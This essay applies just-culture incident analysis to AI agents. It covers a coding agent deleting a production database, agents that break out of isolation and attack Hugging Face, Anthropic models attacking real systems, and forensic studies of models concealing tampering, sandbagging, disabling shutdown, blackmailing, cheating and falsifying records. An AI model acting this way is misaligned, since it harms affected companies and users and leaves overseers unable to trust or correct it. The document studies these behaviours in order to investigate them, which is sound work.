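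The just culture worry that punishment silences reports has a close parallel in AI training. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and others which found that penalizing a model during training for writing about cheating in its chain of thought can lead it to hide the cheating. A developer who responds to an incident by penalizing the incriminating text may lose the best evidence about the next one.

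### Does grading the agent hide the people behind it?

The strongest objection to applying the tree to an agent is that it excuses everyone else. Press coverage of the Replit case blamed the software. Tom's Hardware wrote that it "goes rogue", while Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, led with its apology. But the agent didn't give itself access to the live data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was using the same database for preview, testing and production. People made that decision, and a verdict of "possible reckless violation" against the agent doesn't cover it.

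The framework that Ezell and colleagues propose only partly covers this. It lists excessive access to tools as a contextual factor and design choices as system factors. But it lacks the separate levels for unsafe supervision and organizational influences found in the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, the aviation scheme they cite as a model. An investigator could therefore fill in all three of its categories without naming anyone who approved the deployment.

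It is better to put the human decisions through the tree as well, one at a time. SaaStr asks "Our fault?" about the shared database and says it had never imagined that the two databases would be the same. Many customers without a programming background would probably also have assumed they were separate, so Lemkin would pass the substitution test on that point. Replit's engineers are harder to excuse, because they knew how the product worked. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, seemed to accept this. In a statement quoted by NDTV, he said that the deletion "should never be possible" and promised a refund and a postmortem.

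Users who let agents act without asking look like a clear case of at-risk behavior. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users decide when it must ask for permission, and that some let it make more decisions alone, partly to save time. Marx would presumably treat them like the nurse who stops checking a second identifier, by coaching them and looking at what encourages the habit. Constant requests for approval may encourage it, and approval offers little protection if the person can't see the danger. In the Cursor discussion, one participant pointed out that nobody reviewing a command in the middle of a task works out exactly how Windows will interpret it. A user who had approved the faulty deletion would probably have passed the substitution test too.

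Investigators also have a practical reason to treat these people fairly. Lemkin, Gupta and the Cursor users all published accounts of their own losses, including the access they had granted or the settings they had chosen. Grigorev, a user interviewed by Fortune, said he hoped others would learn from "mistakes I made". If admitting mistakes led to dismissal or a lawsuit, fewer people would come forward, and the companies that hold the logs would have less reason to share them.

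## How can investigators tell whether an agent knew it was taking a risk or breaking a rule?

Reason's tree depends on whether a person knowingly broke a safe procedure, and Marx's line between at-risk and reckless behavior depends on whether they saw the danger. For an AI agent, the answer also affects which fix will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who investigate why models misbehave, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough if the model was only trying to make the program faster, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

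The post reserves "misalignment" for cases where a system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway. This is close to Reason's knowing violation, but it doesn't answer Marx's question, because an agent can knowingly ignore an instruction without seeing any serious risk in doing so.

The post treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations, and investigators can treat knowledge the same way. In this sense, an agent knew that a server was off limits if that information had reached it and affected what it wrote or did.

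### Five kinds of evidence

A rule can be in the text a model received and still have no effect, so an investigator also has to check whether the model understood what it read. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, who build test situations for practicing this kind of investigation, used a control to check this. They gave the model DeepSeek R1 a simple math test along with a note from an earlier copy of itself. The earlier copy had made the questions too easy so that nobody could accurately assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had noticed anything suspicious about the test, R1 answered no in 46.9 percent of runs. R1 might have thought the question didn't cover the note, so Singh and Kroiz changed the story to say that the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then answered no in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood the question and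 was concealing what it had read in the original runs.

The chain of thought can suggest explanations that investigators would not have guessed. R1 often wrote that it was the same model as the note's author and should therefore act consistently with it. To test this, Singh and Kroiz changed the author to a whistleblowing developer, and R1's rate of concealment fell to 7.4 percent. Other models' rates fell by half at most. If R1 had acted mainly because of the autonomous weapons, changing the author should have had a smaller effect.

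However, the reasons a model gives most often may not be the ones that most influence its behavior. In another test by Singh and Kroiz, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and found that the company's main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed this to the investors in 65 percent of runs. When it had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors in every disclosing run, legal compliance in 97 percent of them, and ethics in 84 percent. Yet disclosure fell to 35 percent when Singh and Kroiz removed the ethical problem, and only to 54 percent when they stated that investors faced no risk. When asked to rank its motives instead of listing them, the model usually put human rights first, which fits these changes in disclosure better.

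Another weakness of questioning an agent after the event is that its answers can be unreliable. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to users, and not to confess to them when asked directly. A denial therefore can't clear a model, although most models have had no such training and the study doesn't show that they usually lie about themselves. An admission is also hard to interpret, because the question may prompt the model to consider something it never considered during the incident. A manager who asks a nurse "Didn't you realize that was dangerous?" has the same problem.

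An investigator with access to the model's internals can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic has used one tool that turns activations into a short description in plain language, and another that measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word. The descriptions can include things the model did not represent, and a score for a single word is hard to interpret. Anthropic counts agreement between the tools as meaningful evidence but trusts the model's chain of thought and its answers to questions more, mainly because researchers have more experience with those.

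The last method is to edit one fact or instruction in the record, run the model again many times and compare the results. This doesn't rely on the model's account of itself, and Singh and Kroiz found it by far the most effective way to verify an explanation. But one cause can hide the effect of another. When they moved the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden, disclosure fell only from 65 to 59 percent. After they had removed several of the model's other reasons to disclose, the same edit reduced it from 19 to 3 percent. An investigator who made only the first comparison would have concluded that the country was irrelevant.

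### The model forensics protocol

*Model Incrimination* (Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) combines these methods into a two-step protocol. The investigator reads the chain of thought to form hypotheses about why the model acted, then tests them by changing the environment and running other experiments where needed. Investigators can't check their conclusions against a known true motive, so the standard of evidence is agreement among independent experiments. The researchers now call the approach "model forensics".

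They practiced on six simulated tasks in which models do something concerning. In one coding task, the user asks the model to set up an automatic check for a certain type of error, add a small file and save the changes. But the existing code is full of these errors, so the check blocks the save. The model can either fix them all or break its instructions by getting around the check. Kimi K2 Thinking, a relative of the model in the email test, got around the check in 13 percent of runs, often after writing that the errors would be a lot of work to fix.

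This suggests laziness, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes two tests of that explanation. The model took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as we would expect if it was avoiding effort. When asked about the situation in the third person, it never said that the errors were supposed to be left alone, which we would expect it to say sometimes if it had misunderstood the job. The researchers concluded that the model tends to prefer less work.

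They then looked for signs that the model knew the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check, expecting a model with something to hide to pick a narrow review more often. It didn't, but the researchers don't treat this as proof that the model didn't know. It may have suspected a test, found the choice confusing, or known that it was breaking the rules and been unwilling to cover it up.

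*Model Incrimination* also reports that when frontier models exploit flaws in how a task is scored, they do so strategically, while weaker models do not. And in a math test whose documents warned that a high score would have consequences for deployment, DeepSeek R1 often scored badly on purpose because it read the warning as an instruction to underperform. From the outside, this looks like a model hiding its abilities, but retraining it to be more honest would not address the cause.

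### Confusion or self-preservation?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda had earlier investigated why models working through math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The models had also been told to complete the problems, which they couldn't do if they were shut down. When the researchers made it clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the models stopped disabling the mechanism. Rajamanoharan and Nanda attribute the behavior, which had looked like self-preservation, to confusion about which instruction to follow.

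The clearer instruction may have overridden a weak drive for self-preservation instead of clearing up confusion, since either would stop the behavior. But one sentence about priorities should not have been enough to override a dominant drive, so the result is strong evidence against one and only weak evidence against a slight drive. At least for this task, the fairly obvious fix is to state the priorities clearly.

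The objection is stronger in another of the group's cases. The researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to write a prompt that would make an older model better at math in general, and gave it some sample problems to check its progress. It often cheated by writing the answers to the samples into the prompt. When the software made it state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* takes this as evidence of poor judgment, since the model behaved well once it thought about the problem. But people who know they are cheating also tend to stop if they have to sign a statement about it every few minutes. Investigators can't use an edit to distinguish a careless agent from a dishonest one if the edit would stop both.

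An apparently neutral sentence in a prompt can greatly affect a model's behavior. Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people when threatened with deletion. One line of the prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that line cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86 to 18 percent. Most of the blackmail therefore depended on that line, but the remaining 18 percent still needs an explanation.

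### What did the agents that attacked Hugging Face know?

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified software flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly all were copies of an internal research model, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly.

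Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated at OpenAI for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), finds strong evidence that agents often recognized they were doing something unintended. The instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and the investigators found no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of the job.

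The agents seem to have mainly wanted a passing score. Many had tasks that could not be completed as intended because the flaw could not be exploited. They had found other ways to produce the right answer, but believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They hoped to find information about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems that would help them fool it. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or records of past attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

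The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up the check they feared, so they could have submitted the answers they already had. Their false belief about how to get a good score was a mistake in Reason's sense, but it doesn't excuse the attack, because they correctly believed they didn't have permission.

Some agents hesitated, but their concerns rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided an action that might have disrupted Hugging Face's machines, citing "huge ethical risks", but continued the attack in other ways. A third noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some thought it wasn't their job or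 saw no way to do it.

### How far can the investigation be trusted?

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was too much to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize it, and checked what they could by hand. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The finding about what agents recognized comes from searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts, and the investigators did not have time to inspect the classification of motives closely.

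In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, the agents had falsified records of their actions. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The falsification matters less for judging what the agents knew than it might seem to, because most of the evidence of knowledge comes from their chains of thought, which METR reports they showed little interest in altering.

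The AI analysts are a bigger concern. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. It was also one of the models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. If the analysts were biased in favor of the agents, it would be more striking that they still found so many admissions. But the bias would weaken the report's more reassuring finding that agents rarely tried to hide things from humans, as opposed to automated checks.

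OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model after the incident and restricted access to it, so the investigators could not question it or edit the record to see what it would have done differently. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on questions that left out how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. METR says that it disclosed in the report any other removals important to its conclusions, and that OpenAI was forthcoming with data. It acknowledges that wanting to encourage companies to invite investigators in future affected its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its claims.

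Almost all the evidence about these agents is what they wrote at the time. This is fairly good evidence of whether an agent knew the rule, because an agent that thought it had permission had little reason to write that it didn't. It is weaker evidence of motive, because the Kimi email test shows how far the reasons a model cites can differ from the ones that change its behavior, and nobody could run the equivalent test here.

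### What Anthropic's models believed about their targets

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. The models frequently described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic initially concluded that they had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

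The three models believed quite different things. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed it had permission to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network, and it almost never questioned that assumption. When Anthropic added clues to the record that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its belief that it had permission seems to have influenced whether it attacked.

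In the second case, an internal research model lost its assigned target partway through the test. It spent a long time investigating whether the internet around it was real, decided that it was inside a sealed replica, and attacked neighboring systems that it took for other contestants' targets. It stopped after recognizing the name of a real company, although in most reruns from that point it carried on. Anthropic then inserted statements into the model's reasoning. The model stopped in every rerun with a statement that the situation was real, and in none with a statement that the internet was simulated.

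This supports the view that the model was acting on a false belief, but the model wasn't blameless for holding it. Anthropic showed the evidence the model had gathered to a separate copy, one piece at a time, and the copy judged that 66 percent of it pointed to the real internet, while the original had read only 31 percent that way. The original model also had no approved way to give up. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end the task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In Reason's terms, part of the fault lay with a procedure that required the agent to finish a job it could no longer do.

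### Did Claude Mythos 5 believe that it was in a simulation?

Anthropic is most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that deliberately install new software to check it. The model then used credentials from one of these systems to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model mostly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

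Early in the record, the agent noticed that one website's defenses looked like those of the real internet. In the next step, it wrote that uploading the software to the real repository would be a real attack and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident that everything was simulated. This is the best single piece of evidence that the agent considered the danger, because nobody had prompted it to do so.

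Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model each result the original had received, without the surrounding record. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems, whereas the original had clearly labeled them as real in only three cases, or about 1 percent. This shows that the model could recognize the signs that a system was real, but not that it did so at the time. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, this means the model should have been aware of the risk, which would be negligence.

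The interviews are suggestive but hard to interpret. Anthropic interrupted the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to the plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the software, that figure was close to zero. The model was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its answer was a private note (27 percent compared with 13 percent). An agent that was mistaken would have no obvious reason to answer differently in private.

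The editing experiments are more informative. Anthropic returned to the point just before the model committed itself and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said that its target might be real in 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of runs, about as often as before. If it had been acting because it thought everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it act less often. Only an explicit statement that it was connected to a live system on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of runs.

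Some of this may reflect a tendency to continue whatever is underway. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 percent when three of the model's own turns had followed. Anthropic restarted the model partway through a record that already contained misconduct, so the reruns may partly measure this tendency. An agent that ignores a warning for this reason isn't obviously weighing a risk and accepting it.

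The model's activations add little evidence about what it knew. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the descriptive tool indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive on its own.

### Error, at-risk or reckless?

Marx's categories fit these cases with varying degrees of comfort.

| Case | What the agent seems to have known | Closest category |
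|---|---|---|
| Disabled shutdowns | Both instructions, but not which took priority | Human error |
| R1's low math scores | Misread a warning as an instruction | Human error |
| R1's false answers about the test | That it was concealing tampering | At-risk, if it thought this justified |
| Kimi's coding shortcut | The instruction, with no sign that it saw a serious risk | At-risk |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | That the target was real, but not that it lacked permission | At-risk |
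| Anthropic's internal model | Considered that the targets were real, then wrongly rejected it | At-risk |
| Claude Mythos 5 | That the harm might be real | At-risk or reckless |
| Hugging Face attack | That the attack was outside the task | Reckless or worse |

Anthropic describes what Opus 4.7 did as reckless, but it defines recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. That definition doesn't require the model to be aware of the risk. Under Marx's definition, an agent that sincerely but wrongly thinks it has permission is closer to the nurse who thinks a busy night justifies skipping a check. The disagreement is about what "reckless" means, so readers comparing incident reports from different companies should check which meaning each report uses.

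For Mythos 5, the case for recklessness seems stronger to me. Near the start, when asked how likely it was that its target was real, the model said 5 percent. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 percent. A person who accepted a 5 percent chance of attacking strangers in order to finish an exercise would be taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The model did stop when told outright that the system was real, but this is a weak defense because recklessness doesn't require certainty. The verdict is still open because the model gave its estimate in answer to a question. Its unprompted remark about a real attack shows that the danger came up once, but we can't tell from the record whether a similar concern was still affecting the model more than a thousand actions later, when it published the software.

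The Hugging Face agents are easier to judge as a group than individually, because the investigators did not establish what each of the 700 had recognized. Those that wrote that they had no permission and attacked a real company anyway were at least reckless. Marx's later category of knowingly causing harm may fit them better, since breaking into the company's systems was their plan rather than a risk they took. Some agents joined after other agents had given them assignments, and one OpenAI researcher noted that their training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that believed such an assignment was a legitimate instruction would belong further up the table, with Opus 4.7.

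## Can the substitution test be run by sampling the same model again?

With good enough records, an investigator can measure how often the same model would do the same thing in the same position by restarting it from a recorded step many times and counting the results. Researchers call this resampling, and nobody can do it with a nurse.

### Restarting an agent from a recorded step

The procedure has four steps:

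1. Choose a branch point, the step in the recorded run from which the new continuations will start.
2. Restore what the agent had at that step, including the exact text the model received and the state of every file, database and tool it could reach.
3. Run the same model version from there, with the same scaffolding, temperature and other sampling settings. Do this *n* times, restoring the original state each time.
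4. Count the *k* continuations in which the harmful action occurs, using a rule fixed in advance.

The estimated harmful-action rate is *k*/*n*. If an agent deleted a customer's database and 30 of 100 continuations delete it again, the estimate is 30 percent. Another 100 continuations would probably give a slightly different count, and the standard exact method for proportions gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 21 to 40 percent. With 300 deletions in 1,000 continuations, the interval is 27 to 33 percent, about a third as wide for ten times the computing.

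If none of the 100 continuations deletes the database, the model may still delete it sometimes. When the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no deletions in 100 continuations is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 3 percent. So a result of 0 out of 100 rules out only rates above about 3 percent, and 0 out of 5 would rule out only rates above about 45 percent.

Sampling the same model again has a serious limit when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 100,000 runs, the chance of seeing a failure in 100 draws is about 0.1 percent. An investigator would need around 300,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Yet a product that completes a million runs will have about ten such failures on average.

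Counting harmful runs is easy when the harm is a missing database, but harder when the harm is deception and another model has to judge every transcript. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless runs will report about one harmful run in 100 even if there are none. Shah (2026), who describes a tool for rerunning agents in *Causal Agent Replay*, prefers fixed rules to model judges for any result that people need to trust.

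### Why a reliable failure is not an excuse

Suppose that 90 of 100 continuations delete the database. This may not excuse the agent, even though the substitution test excuses a nurse when 18 of 20 peers would have picked up the wrong vial.

But the nurses are different people in the same situation, so the situation is the obvious explanation for their agreement. The 100 continuations share both the situation and the model. The database's message may have been so misleading that any model would have made the deletion, or the message may have been clear enough and this model is unusually quick to delete things. Both explanations predict about 90 deletions in 100. By Bayes' rule, the count multiplies the odds between them by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so it gives no reason to prefer either one.

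The count does show that the deletion was not a one-off accident, so the next customer whose agent reaches the same point will probably lose a database too. But to tell a careless nurse from an unlucky one, an investigator would need to know both how often that nurse makes the error and how often comparable nurses make it. Sampling the same model again measures how often this agent makes the error, but no number of samples can show how often comparable actors would.

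A low failure rate doesn't clear the model either. A nurse who picks up the wrong vial once in a thousand times may be doing about as well as a person can. A model with the same rate might fail a thousand times in a million runs, and its developer can reduce that number by retraining the model or adding a check.

Resampling the same model in several situations can show that the situation made a difference, but not whether other models would have done the same thing in it. Suppose that the same model deletes a database in 1 of 10,000 ordinary runs but in 90 of 100 continuations from this branch point. Something about the situation clearly made a difference, but the model may also be unusually susceptible to it. Similarly, someone with a peanut allergy is fine after almost every meal and ill after one with peanuts in it, but most other diners would have been fine after that meal too.

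The comparison is more useful for explaining why a failure is rare. An agent that deletes a database once in 100,000 runs may have reached an unusual situation in which it often deletes things, or it may have made an unusual choice in an ordinary situation. If 30 of 100 continuations repeat the deletion, the situation must be rare, perhaps one run in 30,000, or there would have been many more incidents. The developer can then look for the trigger and block it. If none of the 100 continuations repeats the deletion, there may be no trigger to find, and general protection such as backups is a better use of effort.

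Good behavior can also be a fluke. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack in the original run but continued it in most reruns, so an investigator who had only the original record would have given the model too much credit.

### The answer depends on the branch point

The test is informative only if it starts before the false belief, as with the misheard altitude near Nairobi. An investigator with an agent's log has to choose the starting point explicitly. For example, an agent might query a database, get an empty result, conclude that the database is corrupt, and delete it to rebuild it.

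| Branch point | Deletions in 100 continuations |
|---|---|
| Start of the task | 10 |
| After the database returns an empty result | 30 |
| After the agent writes that the database is corrupt | 85 |
| After the agent decides to rebuild it | 99 |

The rate rises from 10 to 30 percent after the database returns something misleading, so the investigator should find out why the database returned it. The rate then rises to 85 percent after a sentence that the model wrote itself. Sampling from after that sentence is like giving the substitute pilot the misheard number, and the result shows little more than that the model acts on its own conclusions. The rate from the start is the relevant one for predicting what will happen to the next customer with a similar task.

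The jump can come early. In a test by Aditya and Gerson, a model had 15 guesses to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024. After each guess, a program output whether to go higher or lower, but the direction was wrong 30 percent of the time. The program's code showed which file contained the number, so the model could cheat by opening that file. Kimi K2 Thinking did so in 76.8 percent of runs.

The model's chance of cheating differed between runs long before it openly considered cheating. Its initial reasoning often ran to more than 300 paragraphs, and it typically first considered cheating openly about 88 percent of the way through, which is where an investigator reading the log would probably put the branch point. But when Aditya and Gerson restarted the model from one kind of first paragraph, it cheated in 96 of 147 runs (65 percent), compared with 63 of 167 (38 percent) from another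 kind. They also took one run of each kind and resampled it every ten paragraphs. The cheating rate stayed high throughout one run but was close to zero by the thirtieth paragraph of the other.

The related model Kimi K2.5 shows an even larger gap. It cheated in 6 of 99 runs sampled from the start. Aditya and Gerson took one of the six cheating runs, kept its first paragraph and resampled everything after it. The model cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. The 95 percent intervals for the two rates are roughly 3 to 13 percent and 69 to 95 percent, so chance can't explain the difference, although the second rate is based on a single selected paragraph.

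That paragraph sets out the rules and limits of the task and doesn't mention cheating. Kimi K2 Thinking also cheated more often in runs that began with more of this kind of reasoning. The environment was the same in both measurements. An investigator who started sampling after the first paragraph would report that Kimi K2.5 nearly always cheats in this situation, while one who started before it would report that it rarely does.

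### Which sentences change what the model does?

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) treated every sentence of a model's reasoning as a possible branch point. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four models, they collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail, then drew 100 continuations for each sentence. Another model sorted the results into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

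To measure how much a sentence mattered, Macar and colleagues compared the outcomes when it stayed in place with the outcomes when the model replaced it with one that had a different meaning. A model often returns to a deleted idea a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until the idea no longer came back, and measured the effect only in continuations without it.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had very little effect on the outcome. They disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, fewer than for any other type of sentence. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means no change. Planning sentences, such as one proposing an email to the executive about his affair, had a larger effect.

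The model would have been about as likely to blackmail the executive without the sentence about survival, so that sentence is poor evidence of what caused the blackmail, even though a prosecutor would probably quote it. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding. A wish to survive could influence a model without appearing in its text, and they studied only one blackmail scenario.

In some cases, an investigator would not find a single sentence where the model went wrong. Macar and colleagues also gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the first part of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they included more of the reasoning.

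*Causal Agent Replay* gives a rule for tracing an outcome to a single step, when there is one. In its example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Resampling the first step also resamples everything after it, so looking up the order can seem to have caused the refund. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment. Here it is the decision to refund, because the command that follows only carries out that decision.

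The rule can mislead when a failure needs two errors. In one of Shah's artificial test cases, each of two steps has a 30 percent chance of going wrong, and harm occurs only if both do. Redrawing both steps cuts the chance of harm from 100 to 9 percent, while redrawing only the later one cuts it to 30 percent. The rule would select the later step, although the earlier one was just as necessary. Shah's tool can instead compute each step's Shapley value, which averages the step's contribution over every combination of fixed and redrawn steps. This gave the two steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step almost nothing. These checks used small artificial models with known answers, so they don't show how well the tool works on a real agent.

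*AgenTracer* (2025) describes a different kind of replay tool, which replaces an agent's recorded actions with guidance from an oracle to find the error that decided the outcome. This can show that a correct action would have saved the run, but not how likely the agent was to take it. Both kinds of tool address the difficulty of finding errors by reading transcripts. *AgenTracer* cites earlier work in which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 read the records of failed runs and correctly identified the faulty part less than 10 percent of the time.

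An investigator can avoid some of these problems by reporting the rate at several branch points instead of choosing one after seeing the results. A rate of 85 percent that sounds damning alone is much easier to interpret beside a rate of 10 percent from the start of the task.

### Were the Hugging Face agents independent draws?

The attack on Hugging Face looks like an unplanned resampling experiment. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them (58 percent) joined the attack. If each agent had been an independent draw, the 95 percent interval for that rate would be about 56 to 61 percent.

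Most of the agents did run the same model, OpenAI's internal research model, and only about 5 percent of the attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol produced 122 (about 10 percent) of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI gave METR because the agent had used the board. Sol's copies may therefore have been less likely to join, and the 58 percent probably combines two different rates. These percentages are approximate, and the copies may not have been active at the same times. The agents also had different tasks and budgets, so they did not start from a common branch point.

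The choice of denominator matters even more. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so even if there were only 20,000, fewer than 4 percent joined the attack. Among agents that used the board, 58 percent joined, though this group may include agents that stopped running before the attack began. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and were still active, over 90 percent joined.

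The assumption of independence fails too, because the agents read each other's messages. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent discovered how to make a Hugging Face server reveal its files. Participation then rose from about 20 to over 90 percent. If that agent had run out of budget a day earlier, hundreds of others might have done something else.

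Some agents also gave orders to others. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. Counting each of the nine as a separate decision to misbehave would be misleading, because their decisions were not independent.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If every pair of agents' decisions has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* agents are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Nobody has measured *ρ* for this incident, but even a modest 0.1 would make 1,200 agents equivalent to only about 10 independent ones. If 6 of those 10 joined, the interval would be roughly 26 to 88 percent.

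An investigator with access to the model could run two better experiments. In the first, they would freeze the message board as it stood on the morning of July 11, show it to one agent and resample that agent many times. This would measure how often a copy joins an attack that other agents have already begun. In the second, they would restart the whole group from July 8 and see whether an attack develops at all. Each restart would involve thousands of agents but count as a single draw, as the real incident does, so even ten draws would be very expensive.

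### Can investigators restore the original conditions?

An agent that deletes a database destroys part of the evidence needed to test the agent. To resample the decision, an investigator needs a copy of the database from before the deletion, and has to run the test on that copy to avoid repeating the harm. Sometimes no copy exists. In the Hugging Face case, resets of the agents' working environments erased some recent activity, and most transcripts had small gaps. Hugging Face had also revoked the stolen credentials and cut off the agents' access.

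A copy can look perfect and still be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random. They continued from each state with a fixed script in place of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

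The saved copies had omitted the current position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp recorded and restored that position, the differences disappeared. But five copies of the same state had always matched one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would not have noticed the fault. The differences never changed the final score in these tests, but the tests didn't include a model, so they can't show how much the differences would affect an agent's choices.

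An investigator can estimate a rate without every continuation matching the original exactly. But if all 100 continuations have the same sequence of tool failures, the result describes only that sequence. A reasonable compromise is to keep failures from before the branch point, which are part of the agent's circumstances, and let later ones vary. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend stating which kind of match a claim requires, then measuring it against the unedited run. They found that existing replay methods, including *Causal Agent Replay*, don't report such a measurement.

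A simpler problem is that a retired model often can't be resampled. Deactivating the internal research model after the Hugging Face attack was a sensible way to contain it, but nobody, including OpenAI's own researchers, could then resample the agents that did most of the damage. Sol was still available to METR, but reruns with Sol would have tested a different model. A developer could contain a model and still allow resampling by keeping an isolated copy for investigators.

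Investigators also can't count on reproducing a run exactly, even with the right model. A computer rounds its results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other users' requests the provider is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces, and that can change the rest of the run. Shah reports that hosted models vary for this reason even at temperature 0, when the software should always pick the most likely token. Some recent models don't let users set the temperature. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed did replay exactly.

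Being unable to reproduce a run exactly matters less for the substitution test than it might seem, because the test relies on variation between reruns. If the system were perfectly deterministic, 100 continuations with the same seed would be 100 copies of one draw. The investigator needs the reruns to vary in the same way the original agent could have varied, which mostly means using the same settings.

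### How well do reruns match real behavior?

OpenAI tested this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases, removed everything after a user's message and had a model write the next reply. They mainly wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave by giving it conversations from its predecessor, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

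One prediction was much less accurate. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that it would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

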